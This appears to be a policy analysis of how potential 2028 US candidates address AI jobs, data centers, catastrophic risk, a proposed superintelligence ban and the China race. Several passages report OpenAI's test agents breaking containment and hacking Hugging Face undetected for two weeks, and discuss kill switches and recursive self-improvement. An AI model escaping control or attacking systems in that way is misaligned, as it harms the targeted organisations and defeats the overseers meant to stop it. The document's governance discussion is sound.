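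The case for protecting children is strong even for people who dislike regulation. Adults are usually left alone because they can weigh risks for themselves, but a thirteen-year-old who spends hours a day with a chatbot has not done so, and the company may earn more the longer the child stays. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told a hearing in late 2025 that chatbots "are causing children to take their own lives", and some bereaved parents make the same claim in lawsuits. The claim is hard to prove in any single case, since a child who confides in a chatbot may already have been in trouble. A legislature can act on weaker evidence than a court needs, but Hawley's bill would also affect adults. Companies would have to check everyone's age to identify the children, so adults who want to talk privately to a chatbot would first have to show who they are.

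### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a potential Democratic candidate, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. Under the bill, the largest technology companies would pay into a new federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, that would help workers. According to CBS News, the money would come from a 5 percent tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and a 50 percent tax on excess profits.

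Advertising would bring in money at once. The usage tax would grow as people used more AI, and the profits tax would raise large sums only if AI companies became very profitable. Because new taxes take time to collect, Congress would lend the fund $30 billion to start, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would support small businesses and paid training for work that relies on human judgment or physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's wage for 26 weeks.

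An example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a laid-off worker earned $1,200 a week and existing benefits replace 40 percent of that. Raising the figure to 75 percent would cost another $420 a week, or

420 × 26 = $10,920

over the full period. The starting $30 billion would cover about 2.7 million such workers once, if the fund spent nothing on anything else. Kelly's own forecasts are larger. Senator Mark Kelly's office's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work* (2025) put the number of possible "job transitions" by 2030 at 12 million. In Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026), he speaks instead of estimates of "12 million unemployed people". Those are very different claims, because many people who change jobs are never unemployed, and the fund's cost depends heavily on which is right.

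The fund's purpose has also changed. In March 2026 Kelly described it as a way to make data center companies pay for electrical infrastructure, so that homeowners' electricity bills would not rise. By September the legislation was mainly about workers. Both uses are defensible, but they would compete for the same money.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements from Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters union. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, a libertarian critique of Kelly's earlier roadmap, describes the approach as a shift from regulating AI to redistributing the money it makes. That description is fair, and Kelly would probably accept much of it. He told the Senate that "we can't expect corporations to help us out of the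 goodness of their hearts".

### Gallego's public jobs

Kelly's fellow Arizona senator, Ruben Gallego, would rather give displaced workers a job than a larger benefit check. He published a framework in June 2026 and a full plan in October. Political Wire's *Ruben Gallego Debuts a New Economic Plan* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the plan includes policies he would champion if he ran for president. He avoided a direct answer when Everett asked him about 2028 for *Gallego rolls out ambitious plan to insulate workers against AI* (2026).

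Senator Ruben Gallego models his jobs plan on the New Deal, under which Franklin Roosevelt's government hired millions of unemployed people in the 1930s. His office's *Middle Class Jobs Plan Memo* (2026) suggests jobs in child care, service nonprofits and public works construction. To pay for them, he would tax data centers' revenue at 10 percent, end their tax breaks, tax companies that replace workers with machines (a "robot tax") and consider a tax on AI tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes all these measures as funding for the jobs program. KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026) instead links the data center tax to community investment.

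Gallego's best argument is that employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software. At the usual rate of 7.65 percent, a company pays $4,590 in tax on a $60,000 salary. A program that did the same work for $64,000 would be cheaper than the employee, even though it costs more before tax. In effect, the government subsidizes automating jobs that a person could do for less. Gallego weakens the point by adding health insurance to the list of costs, since insurance is part of a worker's pay and not a tax.

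A robot tax is hard to write because the law would have to define a robot. It would have to settle whether the term covers self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, or spreadsheets, which replaced rooms of clerks. Tokens are easier to count, and AI providers already bill by them. The data center tax would be simple to collect, but it would fall on more than AI, because data centers also run email, banking and hospital records. A tax on revenue also ignores costs, so a center that takes in $100 million and spends $88 million would lose $10 million of its $12 million profit unless it raised its prices.

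Business groups and conservatives object more to the labor half of the plan, which includes a $20 minimum wage and a goal of tripling union membership by 2035. NOTUS reported on Gallego's interest in sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, and quoted a right-leaning think tank's warning that employers could no longer attract talent "by outbidding their competition". Critics on the left may object that he has not endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies. Gallego told KJZZ that it is hard to say how many jobs AI will displace, and called the plan "a larger bill that has some AI components to it". That breadth strengthens the plan, because low wages and short unemployment benefits would still need fixing if the AI forecasts turned out to be wrong.

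### Newsom's order and "universal basic capital"

Unlike the two senators, Governor Gavin Newsom of California could act without a vote. On 21 May 2026 he signed Executive Order N-6-26, which tells state agencies to study and track AI's effects on work and recommend responses. It does not require employers to change anything. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not regulate AI systems.

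Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI's Impact* (2026) reports that the order gave the state 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment. The labor agency had 180 days, until mid-November, to recommend changes to California's WARN Act, which requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Agencies also had to look at severance pay, retraining and worker ownership.

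The dashboard appeared on 25 June, well ahead of schedule. It draws on unemployment insurance data, which record that someone lost a job and in which industry, but little about why. The data also miss graduates who never found a first job, since people without a work history generally cannot claim benefits. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, the dashboard could be late to show the effect. An expanded WARN Act or Hawley's reporting bill would also struggle to establish why jobs were lost, because companies may blame AI for layoffs to sound modern, or blame something else to avoid bad publicity.

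The most novel idea in the order is "universal basic capital". Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone. Basic capital instead gives everyone a share in assets such as company stock, so that people who lose wages to AI would own part of what replaced them. According to the Miami Herald, public wealth funds would make the investments. A rough calculation shows how large such a fund would have to be. To pay 39 million Californians $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return, it would need

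39 million × $1,000 ÷ 0.04 = $975 billion.

Newsom later called for a national fund with a "major stake" in the AI economy, and for a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. The Coffman Chronicle's *Newsom Is Right About AI Wealth and Wrong About Government Ownership* argues that a paralegal who loses her job does not need Washington to profit from the company that replaced her. This is a good objection to the fund as a way to protect workers, because a dividend for everyone pays her no more than it pays her former boss. It is a weaker objection to basic capital as a way to share wealth. A government that owns a large part of the AI industry also has a reason to regulate it lightly.

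### Buttigieg and Ossoff

Stokel-Walker's guide to the contenders lists eight leading potential candidates, including Pete Buttigieg and Jon Ossoff. It omits Kelly, Gallego and Hawley, who have the most detailed bills and plans on jobs.

Buttigieg, the transportation secretary under Biden, wrote an essay in 2025 arguing that the country was still underreacting to AI. In February 2026 he called for "a new social contract" in response to AI, according to Axios' *Dems' big AI retreat* (2026). The phrase refers to what citizens and their government owe one another, so it could equally describe Kelly's fund, Gallego's jobs or Newsom's shares. By the three grades, it counts as a remark. He could reasonably say that nobody knows yet which jobs AI will change and that principles should come before programs, but primary voters would still want to know who would pay.

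In June 2023 Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, chaired a hearing on AI and human rights where Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described a fake kidnapping call in what sounded exactly like her daughter's voice. The hearing shows that he noticed near-term harms before most of his likely rivals, but chairing it did not commit him to a position on what the law should be.

### Governors and data centers

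For several Democratic governors, AI first arrived as a construction project. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* quotes Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania promising in September 2025 to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy". Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer welcomed a multibillion-dollar OpenAI project that she said would bring 2,500 construction jobs and more than 450 permanent ones on site. Then household power bills rose, residents blamed the data centers, and by February 2026 three governors had changed their tone:

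| Governor | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JB Pritzker, Illinois | Signed tax breaks for data centers in 2019 | Proposed suspending the tax breaks for two years |
| Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania | Declared the state "all in on AI" and promoted a $20 billion Amazon investment | Called for more oversight and said he shared residents' concerns |
| Wes Moore, Maryland | Signed a 2024 law removing obstacles to construction and vetoed a study of the effects | Issued guidelines that projects must meet to win his support |

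All three faced re-election that year, which probably explains the timing. None of them stopped construction, and Pritzker's proposal only withdraws a subsidy. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York later went further and paused new data centers for a year.

Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, who is also considering a run and did not face voters in 2026, gave Axios the clearest version of the new position. He said developers should "pay for 100% of your power", pay a fair share of taxes and "be embraced by the community". The first condition matters most and needs the most careful wording, because it works only if it includes grid costs. If a utility spends $1 billion on new lines and plants for a data center and spreads the cost over two million households, each household pays $500. A company that paid for all the electricity it used, but not for the new lines, could claim to have met Beshear's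 condition while households still paid for those lines.

Trump has made a version of the same promise. Major technology companies signed his Rate Payer Protection Pledge, which commits them to supplying their own power. Kelly called it a "handshake deal". The main disagreement is about enforcement. Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, wants the benefits, including no rise in household bills, to be legally binding.

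### What the unions want

Candidates who promise to protect workers face unions that disagree about data centers. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, made AI a main subject of its 2026 convention in Minneapolis, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Its resolution says elected leaders can stand with Big Tech's drive for profit or with working people, but not both. Speakers attacked software that monitors employees, digital replicas of workers and discriminatory algorithms.

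The unions want rules more than studies. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said that Newsom's order "says the right things, but it's just more research". Lorena Gonzalez, the president of California's union federation, was slightly more positive, telling the Daily Journal that it offered "a little sliver of hope".

The choice in the resolution is less simple than it sounds. Building trades unions want data center construction work, so Lynch and others oppose the national moratorium that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders support. The Teamsters want a human operator in every self-driving truck, a demand that a candidate can only accept or refuse. When Axios asked whether Shapiro agreed with it, his spokesperson declined to say.

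### Costs, stand-ins and silence

Several of these plans have no stated cost. Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much his taxes would raise. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) found that the party, a small left-wing group that proposes its own jobs guarantee, had not specified how the program would work. CBS News reports that economists have seen no major job displacement from AI so far, so a critic can say that Democrats are designing expensive programs for a problem that has not appeared.

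One reply comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, according to Fortune (2026). If the industry took in $100 billion a year, the tax would raise $3 billion, enough for only 60,000 public jobs at $50,000 each. A better reply is to tie the size of a program to unemployment. A bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas would create a token tax that rises with unemployment, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would extend jobless benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Such triggers cost little if the forecasts are wrong, and Kelly and Gallego could both adopt them.

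Another complaint is that data centers have come to stand for AI as a whole. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Harris's 2024 campaign, called them "just one manifestation" of people's anxiety. Even if a company pays its data center's full power bill, the software running there can still replace a paralegal or befriend a lonely child. Governors can answer that they have power over data centers, since AI companies need land, electricity and local consent. That is a good reason to start with data centers, though it does not help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

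The plans for workers also include little on catastrophic risk. This is harder to defend in a plan for mass unemployment than in a plan for cheaper electricity, because an AI system able to do most office work would probably also be able to do much of what worries people about weapons and loss of control. A candidate who expects AI to replace that many workers should also address those dangers. In partial defense, a tax bill need not cover everything, and some of these politicians have acted elsewhere. Newsom has signed a law on frontier AI, and Hawley has his testing bill. Fairly ordinary AI could also put many people out of work without threatening anyone's life. But a candidate who relies on that possibility is forecasting how capable AI will become, and should defend the forecast.

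## The case for controlling or halting the most powerful AI

Most potential 2028 candidates avoided discussing catastrophic AI risk until September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, Democrats called for federal inspectors, kill switches and criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and a few allies wanted to go further and stop companies from developing the most advanced AI, at least temporarily.

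### August 2026: one direct answer

In late August, Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, according to its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. None endorsed a halt, and almost none criticized the idea.

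Axios quoted an answer from an unnamed person, probably Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago: "A pause is fine — but then what?" He then discussed energy and building permits, which would matter more for a pause on data centers than for machines that escape control. Representative Ro Khanna of California said he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and thought the technology should follow the principles of the pope's first encyclical.

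The wording of the question may explain some of the silence. Few people would defend building uncontrollable machines, but a candidate who said yes would seem to endorse halting the whole technology. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought some candidates might be waiting for the midterm elections in November.

Buttigieg, Khanna and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut were all on record about AI's dangers more than a year before the subject became urgent in Washington. Buttigieg's 2025 essay mentioned AI's "physically dangerous" effects and came a week after a similar piece by Murphy, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Khanna had raised independent checks on safety standards at a House hearing.

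### September: Coxon, Amodei and Obama

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", or AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

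Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. Some former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what its developers intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He said that current models pose relatively little risk, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help.

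Four days later, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, arguing that safety measures needed time to catch up. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. His most specific warning was that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like those that hacked the company Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking large numbers of computers. He wrote that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the essay. Amodei's warning is less extreme than Coxon's, but it describes a mechanism and gives a time frame, so people can judge by September 2027 whether he was roughly right.

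Around the same time, Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI. At an event with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, he said he would tell voters "Here's our plan for safety", offer a plan to protect children, and explain in concrete terms where jobs might disappear and how government would respond, according to AP's *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based on AP, adds that he urged people with White House ambitions to develop a "very clear plan" for AI. He left the content of the plan to Democrats. His three subjects, safety, children and jobs, combined catastrophic risk with the near-term harms that most of the party already preferred to discuss.

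The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company employees and included some Republicans, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, another potential candidate, called AI a "catastrophic risk" and recalled Elon Musk telling him that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. Cruz said he was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The White House was less receptive. Trump called the danger a hoax, and Vance suspected the companies of a Trojan horse.

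Some Democrats doubted the warning too. One senior House Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

### Alarm and proposals

Many of the statements that followed expressed alarm but called for little action. The table lists separately what nine potential Democratic candidates warned about and what they called for. It draws on public statements, Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* and, for Khanna and Van Hollen, ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

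| Potential candidate | Alarm | Request |
|---|---|---|
| JB Pritzker, Illinois governor | AI's threat to humanity is becoming clearer | "Immediate action" from industry and Washington |
| Mark Kelly, Arizona senator | Washington needs to "wake up" | None in that statement |
| Ruben Gallego, Arizona senator | AI is a "true existential threat" | A bipartisan select committee in Congress |
| Chris Murphy, Connecticut senator | Companies are in a race to build a "death machine" | Regulation that lets research continue safely |
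| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland senator | OpenAI's models have repeatedly broken containment | Withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unless the company can guarantee its safety |
| Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania governor | States cannot handle the risk alone | Federal rules on independent oversight and transparency |
| Jon Ossoff, Georgia senator | Leaders are sleepwalking into a revolution | Inspectors in AI laboratories, defenses against bioterrorism, a law and a treaty |
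| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | "Of course" AI threatens humanity | Regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation, and a kill switch |
| Ro Khanna, California congressman | People could lose control of self-improving AI | A federal agency, certification with criminal penalties, and a ban on self-improving AI |

Kelly only made a remark, and Pritzker did barely more, but most of the others took positions. Murphy said the problem could "easily be solved" by regulation, but he did not say how to decide which research may continue, which is the hard part. Van Hollen was more specific, naming a product and a company, but he did not name the law under which the government could order the product's withdrawal. Khanna came closest to a commitment by listing what a new agency should do and who should face penalties, though he had not yet put these ideas in a bill.

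Gallego's committee would not bind any company, but it could bring together work that several committees now share. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon also supported a select committee, because it could "do that work for me". So members of Congress may back the idea because they take the danger seriously or because they want someone else to deal with it.

Two governors could point to laws as well as statements. On 6 July, two months before Coxon resigned, Pritzker signed a law requiring outside safety audits of AI models (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). On 9 September, Newsom signed a law that sets rules for independent auditors, and on 18 September he ordered the state to speed up its work on outside oversight and kill switches. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI supported the California one. Their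 support made the laws easier to pass, but it also suggests that neither company expected the audits to restrict it much.

### A regulator, certificates and a ban on self-improvement

Khanna and Buttigieg want the government to regulate AI as it regulates nuclear power and aviation. Companies in those industries have to show that a product is safe before they expose the public to it, whereas Biden's order only required AI companies to submit reports. For example, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design.

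Nuclear regulation fits AI better than aviation regulation does, because AI can be dangerous before a product goes on sale. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke out and compromised Hugging Face, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. A certificate required only at release would not have prevented that. Nuclear regulators license a plant before it operates and keep inspectors on site afterward. An AI regulator would need similar authority over training and over what companies do with unreleased models. Ossoff's call for inspectors in the laboratories would help, but Khanna's penalty for releasing an uncertified model would not address harm done before release.

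Khanna also wants criminal or civil liability for people who create AI that does illegal things. Criminal penalties avoid the main weakness of Vivek Ramaswamy's liability rule, because an executive can go to prison for harm that the company could never pay for. They are harder to apply when nobody intended the crime, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or at least recklessness. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not tell the agents to hack Hugging Face. It would be simpler to punish a company's officers for skipping a required test or hiding its result, because people choose to do those things.

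The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement addresses the danger that worried Hubinger most. If AI does most of the work of designing AI, each model could help produce the next one faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model takes 12 months to build and each model cuts the time for the next by 30 percent. The times would be

12 → 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 → 8.4 × 0.7 ≈ 5.9 months.

Supporters of a ban argue that if AI began to speed up its own development, officials would have little time to notice and respond. A regulator that needs six months to test a model would fall behind if new models arrived faster than that. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could prevent such a speedup, and nobody knows whether the gains would continue for long.

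It is hard to decide what to ban. Today's models already write code inside AI companies, so a ban on any AI help with AI research would outlaw ordinary work. Khanna described a system that improves itself, exceeds human ability and "has us lose control", but a law that applied only after people had lost control would come too late. A rule between these two might require a person to approve every major training run and every change to a model's safety limits. Approval could still become a formality if that person had hundreds of requests a day. Khanna called for a "pause" in the text of his post and a "ban" in the attached video.

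Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, a Bulgarian report from December, describes the restriction as one of the Democratic Party's more controversial ideas. Connor Leahy, a director of the campaign group ControlAI, said that interest in Congress had risen sharply, although he has a reason to present the cause as gaining support.

The kill switch is the most popular proposal and probably the easiest to support. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers to build one into their systems. A switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. The switch would also need to work on copies running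 on other people's computers, which the developer may be unable to reach.

### Sanders's ban

Sanders, a Vermont independent who twice ran for the Democratic nomination, announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders is 85, and few people expect him to run for president again. But Khanna and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York co-sponsored the House version, a month after declining to endorse his call for a halt.

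Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake and not merely ease off the gas. He also points out that AI companies had promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each made some version of that promise, and his office said none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep it. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had temporarily paused some of its training in August, but Sanders wanted far more than a short pause by one company. Casar made a similar argument, saying that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

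The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do several things:

- It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence.
- It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
- It would put the department in charge of monitoring frontier AI, removing dangerous abilities and destroying any superintelligence that somebody built.
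- It would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.
- It would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill is a commitment under the three grades, and it is by far the firmest statement about catastrophic risk from anyone in the 2028 discussion. Its definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks before Sanders introduced it. The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that this already described existing chatbots. The later version, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires AI that exceeds human performance across most domains,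 or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The new wording is better, but it still doesn't specify whether "human" means an ordinary person or the best expert in each field, which could greatly change when the ban begins to apply.

The pause lasts until the new department has its rules, so it has no fixed end. A president could end it quickly by writing weak rules or prolong it for years by writing them slowly. Congress could limit both problems by setting a deadline and listing the tests the rules must include.

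Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a statement by Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Cerón Uribe's reasoning may be more useful to a candidate, since voters can accept it without believing that disaster is likely or that the benefits are imaginary.

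Ocasio-Cortez supports the ban but distrusts some of the arguments for it. She told her email list that billionaires want people to believe robots will destroy humanity, and that "the tech oligarchs themselves" are the biggest threat. She called for strict safety standards, public oversight and the use of existing law against companies that cause harm. Her two views are compatible, because if the main danger is a few owners with too much power, superintelligence would give them more.

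Others on the left dismiss superintelligence entirely. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams in November, said there was "no risk" of it coming and that the danger was "technofascists". If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would do no harm, because superintelligence could never be built. The pause on advanced AI would still have drawbacks, so her view is an objection only to that half of Sanders's bill.

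Democrats won control of the next Congress in the midterms, and in early December Sanders said that the government should treat AI as a national emergency. But the party had reached no consensus. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. These would regulate frontier AI without halting it, and any of them would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

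### A data center pause is a different policy

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had earlier made a separate proposal to pause the building of data centers. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026 without Senate co-sponsors. It would stop construction until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), the halt covers expansions as well as new sites, and the laws would have to address safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labor standards. Ocasio-Cortez leads the effort in the House.

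Catastrophic risk was part of the reason for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act from the start. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill's provisions, cites Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Amodei's doubts about whether humanity is ready for such power. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, also cites the 2023 pause letter. Supporters hoped the moratorium would give Congress time to write rules.

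A pause on data center construction limits how fast computing power grows, but it does not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. A company that uses 30 percent of its computers for training and 70 percent to serve customers could double the computing power it devotes to training by cutting the customers' share to 40 percent. Researchers could also find methods that need less computation. Existing data centers are large enough for frontier training, so a construction pause would at most slow the next few generations of models.

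A halt to frontier AI, by contrast, would stop the most dangerous projects wherever they run, but a town could still get a huge data center for ordinary business software, and higher power bills with it. A candidate whose main concern is electricity or water therefore has good reason to support only the construction pause, while one who fears losing control of AI should want more than that.

Khanna told Axios that he supports a pause on data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three presidential battleground states where he said companies had forced the projects on communities. His argument is about local consent rather than AI safety, since a model trained in Texas would be no safer than one trained in Michigan.

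### Does a chance of disaster justify acting first?

Supporters of strong controls mainly argue that the people who know AI best see a real chance of a disaster that nobody could undo. They say that no company will stop alone, because its rivals would overtake it, and that government therefore has to act before there is proof.

Supporters have several estimates to cite for the first step. Amodei gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Hubinger's figure is above 10. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette, in which the chance of dying is

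1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17 percent.

These figures describe different things, though they look similar. Amodei's "really badly" could include outcomes far short of extinction, and only Hubinger gave a time limit. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon could also reasonably object that the figures are experts' guesses rather than measurements.

Uncertainty weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because what matters for policy is how much a pause would lower the risk. Suppose that a one-year pause cut the chance of extinction by a single percentage point. Counting only the 340 million people who live in the United States, the expected gain would be

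340,000,000 × 0.01 = 3.4 million lives.

People who want faster AI development argue that superintelligence could cure diseases, so delaying it would also lead to deaths. But about three million Americans die each year from all causes, so even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to slightly fewer deaths than the pause would prevent.

The calculation is limited because nobody knows whether a pause would cut the risk by one percentage point, a hundredth of a point or nothing. A year in which companies merely waited to resume would probably achieve very little, so Emanuel's "then what?" is a serious question. The calculation also supports Sanders's temporary pause much better than his permanent ban, because the ban's costs continue every year while the gain comes only once. Sanders could answer that a later Congress can repeal the ban if scientists learn how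 to control superintelligence.

Enforcement is the second problem. Frontier training takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would know where to look. Employees like Coxon could also report violations if the law protected them, as Khanna has proposed. But the rules would have to reach abroad too, and people disagree about whether China would gain from an American halt. A person who faces 20 years in prison is also entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a ban on abilities would be hard to obey. Congress could instead require a license for training above a computing threshold like the one in Biden's order, which is a crude measure but one that companies can follow.

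Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to tell why they act as they do. This is a good reason to start inspections early, but it also raises a doubt about certification, since a certificate means little if inspectors cannot understand the models they test.

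Critics can also call the Democrats opportunists, though new evidence gave politicians good reason to change their minds. Some who would not answer Axios in August were describing threats to humanity two weeks later, after a post had gone viral and Obama had told them to campaign on the subject. The change was convenient seven weeks before an election. But investigators had published details of the July hack in late August, and in September, people inside Anthropic confirmed that they took extinction seriously.

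Support from opportunistic candidates is likely to be shorter-lived, though their motives don't make the danger any smaller. Buttigieg, Murphy and Khanna raised the risks in 2025, when there was little to gain from it, and Pritzker signed his audit law before Coxon was known. Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez put their names to a bill that most of their party has avoided. Candidates who did no more than express alarm in the week Coxon resigned have given up nothing so far and could easily drop the subject.

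## Does competition with China rule out caution?

Opponents of a rule or pause for powerful AI usually argue that China would carry on without one. In 2024, both presidential nominees treated AI as a contest with China, and they agreed on almost nothing else about it. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, judged that either winner would pursue American supremacy in AI, but that the candidates differed over how far government should set standards. It predicted that "talk of safety may give way to talk of security". That was largely right, but by late 2026 politicians were also citing security as a reason to control AI companies.

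### Three policies, one rival

Politicians describe AI as a race with China to support at least three policies. One is to leave AI companies unregulated. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Companies also make this argument. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

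Candidates have also cited competition with China to argue for "safe leadership", the idea that the country that leads in AI can write the rules, so good rules are part of winning. Kamala Harris's record fits this best, though as nominee she mostly talked about winning. A third argument is against selling advanced chips to China. Harris attacked Donald Trump over chip sales in their 2024 debate, and Will Hurd had called for strict export controls a year earlier.

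The argument for leaving companies alone conflicts with the argument for stopping their chip sales to China, since export controls are regulations that cost American companies money. Candidates who want both have to explain why national security justifies regulating Nvidia's chip sales but not OpenAI's models.

Race framing also affects which policies seem reasonable to discuss. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and participants described rival approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, so this was not just a Republican practice. A close reading of hearings cannot show whether these arguments changed any senator's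 vote.

### The argument step by step

The argument against caution needs four premises:

1. AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safety rules would slow American developers enough to matter.
4. A country that is ahead can use its lead to make AI safe.

If China were far behind, the United States could develop AI slowly without losing its lead, and if rules slowed development only a little, it could adopt them and stay ahead. The fourth premise is a reply to people who say that racing is itself the danger.

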